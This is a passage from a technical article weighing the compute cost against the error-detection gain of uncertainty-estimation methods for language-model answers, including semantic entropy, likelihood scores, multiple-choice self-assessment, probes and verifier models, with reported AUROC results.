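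For short answers, even a small advantage from sampling is cheap. At an assumed price of $1 per million generated tokens, ten extra 20-token samples for each of 1,000 questions cost $0.20, or about four cents per extra error caught with an advantage of 0.02. Sixteen reviews would do the same job but would almost certainly cost more. If each sample is a 5,000-token chain of reasoning, however, sampling costs $50. At $1 per review, the 16 reviews cost only $16, so sampling is not worth buying for an advantage of 0.02, though it is for an advantage of 0.10. In most of the settings that Xiong and colleagues tested, the gain from sampling was no more than 0.02.

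Each sample takes 8.75 times as many operations with a 70-billion-parameter model as with an 8-billion-parameter one, and the larger model usually makes fewer errors to catch. If the small model gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong and the large one gets 50 wrong, with 200 answers reviewed for each, an edge of 0.02 for sampling catches 5 extra errors with the small model and 1.7 with the large one. Each extra error caught then takes about 26 times as many operations with the large model. This is a reason to sample mainly from small models even if the edge doesn't shrink as models grow. However, catching a large model's error may be worth far more if the model is used for medical or legal work.

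The normal distributions are the weakest part of this calculation. AUROC averages over all possible review budgets, so a score can have the higher AUROC but perform worse at the budget in use, as sampling did with the tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Discrete semantic entropy can also produce ties. If all ten samples agree on 900 of 1,000 questions, those 900 get the same score, and reviewers with time for 200 answers have to pick 100 of them at random. Using likelihood to break the ties takes no extra compute if the model returns token probabilities.

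### How AUROC rises with the number of samples

Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Self-Assessment*, measured semantic entropy with 2, 4, 8 and 16 extra samples on seven open models. They used 9,960 questions from TriviaQA and 3,610 from Natural Questions. They scored the greedy answer, drew the extra samples at a temperature of 0.5 and used GPT-4.1 as the judge. The next table shows the advantage of semantic entropy over sequence likelihood for the five models from two families.

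| Model | TriviaQA, 2 samples | TriviaQA, 16 samples | Natural Questions, 2 samples | Natural Questions, 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.122 | −0.022 | −0.023 | +0.044 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.134 | −0.027 | −0.028 | +0.049 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −0.126 | −0.012 | −0.028 | +0.049 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.039 | −0.018 | −0.022 | −0.001 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.051 | −0.038 | −0.030 | −0.045 |

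With two samples, semantic uncertainty did worse than the answer's likelihood, which needs no extra samples, for every model on both question sets. On TriviaQA, it still did worse with 16 samples. On Natural Questions, it did better than likelihood for the Qwen models from four samples onward, but each further sample added less. For Qwen2.5-32B, the AUROC gain per added sample was 0.022 from two to four samples, 0.005 from four to eight, and less than 0.002 from eight to 16. For Gemma-3-27B on the same questions, AUROC fell slightly, from 0.725 with two samples to 0.710 with 16.

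Across the three Qwen2.5 models, which range from 7 to 32 billion parameters, the advantage of 16 samples over likelihood scores hardly changes on either question set, so there is no sign that sampling loses value over this range. In Gemma, the advantage falls with size, but sampling was already slightly worse than likelihood scores at 12 billion parameters.

On one-sentence news summaries, the benefit of sampling depends heavily on which likelihood score it is compared with. For Qwen2.5-32B, semantic entropy with eight samples had an AUROC of 0.697, against 0.493 for sequence likelihood and 0.670 for length-normalised likelihood, which needs only a single pass. The extra compute for sampling therefore improves AUROC by only 0.027 over the normalised score, compared with 0.204 over sequence likelihood.

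Stated confidence also improves with repetition. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* compared one statement of confidence with the average over five samples on three open-ended question sets. When models reasoned before reporting a percentage, the average AUROC rose from 0.722 to 0.808. The gain was 0.084 for Qwen3-4B, 0.141 for Qwen3-30B, 0.095 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.024 for GPT-5-mini. With a prompt that asked for several candidate answers and a probability for each, GPT-5-mini gained nothing. The repeated version can also choose a different answer, so part of these changes may come from a change in which answers were right. Even so, five samples helped some models much more than others, and the gains don't follow model size.

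### Getting more out of a few samples

Cao and colleagues propose a version of P(True) that shows the model rival answers in a multiple-choice question. They group the greedy answer and the samples by meaning, list one answer from each group, add "None of the above", and ask the same model to choose. The confidence score is the probability the model gives to the letter of the greedy answer.

With two extra samples, this score had an AUROC of 0.933 for Qwen2.5-32B on TriviaQA and 0.840 on Natural Questions, ahead of likelihood by 0.050 and 0.077. Sixteen samples raised the AUROC only to 0.941 and 0.851. The score beat likelihood for all seven models on both datasets, by 0.025 to 0.108. In the Qwen2.5 family, its lead was larger at 14 and 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion, which fits earlier signs that larger models evaluate their own answers more accurately.

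Going from ten samples to two saves less than 80% of the compute, because the model also has to read the multiple-choice question. If that adds 100 tokens, a 70-billion-parameter model uses 14 trillion operations for reading and 5.6 trillion for the two samples. The total of 19.6 trillion is 30% less than ten samples need. The saving in time is larger because a server reads tokens in parallel. With long answers, generation uses most of the compute, and the saving approaches 80%.

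Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, keep semantic entropy but estimate it more efficiently. They start with a belief about how probability is divided among meanings and update it with each sample. They also require each meaning to be at least as probable as all the distinct wordings seen for it put together. Suppose three samples all give the same one-word answer, and only two meanings are possible. Counting alone gives an entropy of zero, whatever the answer's probability. Under this requirement, the entropy can be at most 0.33 if the answer has a probability of 0.9, but could be as high as 0.69 if it has a probability of 0.3.

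Ciosek and colleagues report the same AUROC as earlier estimators with 59% of the samples. A method that used ten samples would need about six, which lowers the compute at 70 billion parameters from 28 to 16.5 trillion operations and the number of pairs to compare from 45 to 15. Their method can also vary the number of samples, drawing more only for questions where the entropy is still uncertain. This reduces the average compute, but the samples must then be drawn one after another, so hard questions take longer.

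They find it counterintuitive that their estimator is useful with just one sample. One sample always forms a single group, so the estimate can differ between questions only through that sample's probability, which makes it a likelihood score in another form.

Evidential semantic entropy has the same property when samples agree. *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) addresses a flaw in the usual rescaling, which ignores how much of the model's probability the samples miss. For example, suppose five samples fall into groups that hold 62.5%, 12.5%, 12.5% and 12.5% of the observed probability. Semantic entropy is 1.07 whether the samples cover 80% of the model's probability or 40%. The evidential method keeps the missing probability and spreads it over all possible meanings, including one for everything not yet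 seen. It also allows for vague answers, such as "queen elizabeth", which leaves open which queen. The two cases then score 1.27 and 1.52 in natural logarithms.

If all the samples share one meaning and their distinct wordings have a total probability $p$, the method assigns that meaning a probability of $p+(1-p)/2$ and the unseen alternative $(1-p)/2$. The score is 0.12 when $p$ is 0.95 and 0.56 when $p$ is 0.5. The method therefore uses likelihood to separate questions that semantic entropy would score the same.

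Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues report better results than seven baselines, including semantic entropy, using five samples and short answers. The computation for their grouping step grows with the cube of the number of samples instead of the square, but this hardly matters with five. When models are confident, though, much of the gain from both this method and the Bayesian one may come from the likelihood they use, so a user would want to know how much better they perform than G-NLL.

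A third approach needs no token probabilities. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrow from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. If $n$ samples contain $k$ meanings and $f_1$ of those appear only once, the estimated number of meanings is

$$\hat S=\frac{kn}{n-f_1}$$

If ten samples express three meanings, split seven, two and one, the estimated number of meanings is 30/9, or about 3.3. McCabe and colleagues take the larger of this estimate and another based on the entailment probabilities, then correct the entropy for what the samples missed. They compared ten-sample estimates with semantic entropy from 100 samples, for five models on four question sets. The correction lowered the mean squared error in all 20 cases, by between 31% and 64%.

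A more accurate entropy estimate doesn't guarantee a higher AUROC, though McCabe and colleagues detected wrong answers better with their corrected estimate than with other entropy estimates. The correction can do little when the samples are unanimous. If all ten samples have the same meaning, the formula gives an estimate of exactly one meaning, and only the entailment classifier's uncertainty can distinguish between such questions. The method should therefore help most with models whose samples often disagree.

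### Cheaper grouping, and probes that need no samples

Grouping answers by their embeddings takes less computation than pairwise entailment because it requires encoding each answer once instead of processing every pair. Encoding ten 40-token inputs with a 0.4-billion-parameter encoder takes about 0.3 trillion operations, compared with up to 5.8 trillion for pairwise entailment. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this reduces the total for sampling and grouping from at most 9 trillion operations to 3.5 trillion. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it reduces the total by at most a sixth.

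In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) tested a program that groups answer embeddings around representative answers. It rejects loose groups and chooses the number of groups by how compact and well separated they are. Across four models of about 7 billion parameters and five question sets, it had the best or joint best AUROC in 15 of 20 settings. Its gains over grouping by entailment were often small, such as 0.796 against 0.791 for Falcon-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, with a reported error of 0.02 on each. The researchers chose two thresholds separately for every model and question set, using the AUROC on labelled answers, so a user without such labels may do worse.

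The loss from replacing entailment with embeddings depends on the threshold. When Cao and colleagues made this change in their own method, AUROC for Qwen2.5-32B fell by 0.004 on TriviaQA and 0.017 on Natural Questions at the best threshold. At the worst threshold for one of the embeddings, it fell by 0.073 on Natural Questions. Embeddings can place two answers close together even when they give different dates or names, and grouping has to detect those differences. In the black-box evaluation, four scores that use graded entailment averaged about 0.78, compared with 0.765 and 0.771 for two embedding-based scores. Semantic entropy, which uses strict groups, averaged 0.761. Replacing its grouping step with one that needs less compute may therefore reduce its performance only slightly.

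A *semantic entropy probe* needs no sampling once it is trained. It is a small classifier that uses the model's hidden states, the internal numbers the model computes while answering, to predict whether semantic entropy would be high. Training the probe requires sampled answers but no labels marking which are correct.

Cao and colleagues trained a probe to predict their own confidence score, using 16 samples for each of about 7,000 TriviaQA questions. On other TriviaQA questions, it did about as well as a probe trained on correctness labels. On Natural Questions, which it had not seen in training, it clearly beat both that probe and one trained on semantic entropy. Generating the training samples takes as much compute as drawing ten samples for each of about 11,000 questions, so the probe makes up for that compute after about 11,000 questions, whatever the model's size. After that, it saves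 nearly all of the 28 trillion operations per question that sampling requires at 70 billion parameters. The probe works only for the model whose hidden states it was trained on, and only for users with access to those states.

### Other ways to spend the compute

Since likelihood comes with the first answer, a system can sample only when likelihood is ambiguous. In the example with 1,000 answers and 200 reviews, it could send the 100 least likely answers straight to review, accept the 600 most likely, and sample for the remaining 300 to choose the other 100 to review. This cuts the compute used for sampling by 70%, to an average of 8.4 trillion operations per question for the large model. Under the same normal distributions, 61 of the 200 errors would be among the accepted answers and would be missed. Reviewers could then catch at most 139 errors, compared with the 117 they would catch if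 the system sampled every question and sampling had an edge of 0.10. The scheme fails if likelihood is uninformative, as it often is after a long chain of reasoning.

A second model can reveal errors that the first repeats in every sample. The black-box evaluation describes work that compares a model's answer with a separate verifier's, where even a weaker verifier added useful information. An 8-billion-parameter verifier would need 0.32 trillion operations to write its answer, about a ninth of what one more sample from the 70-billion-parameter model would need. Its answer also provides some evidence about the divergence term from the theory, which resampling the same model can't do. But a weak verifier will often disagree because it doesn't know the answer, and two models trained on similar text may share a misconception.

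For users of a small model, the main alternative to sampling is a larger model. With ten extra samples, the 8-billion-parameter model needs 3.5 trillion operations for generation, more than the 2.8 trillion that the 70-billion-parameter model needs to generate one answer. But the larger model also needs 8.75 times as many operations to process the prompt. Even when the small model's total includes all the operations for entailment grouping, the large model uses less compute only for prompts shorter than about 50 tokens. With a 300-token prompt, the small model with sampling needs at most 14 trillion operations, while the large model without sampling needs 45 trillion.

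Mixture-of-experts models can greatly reduce the compute this upgrade requires. In the black-box evaluation, Qwen3-4B answered 48% of TriviaQA questions correctly and Qwen3-30B answered 72%, when both reasoned first and gave one answer. The larger model uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, so it performs fewer operations per token than the smaller one, although it needs far more memory. On 1,000 questions, the switch would prevent about 236 errors, compared with the 27 extra errors that reviewers would catch with an edge of 0.10. Accuracy rose less on the other two open-ended sets, by 9 and 6 percentage points. Someone who already uses the strongest model available can't upgrade this way, and each sample they draw also takes the most compute.
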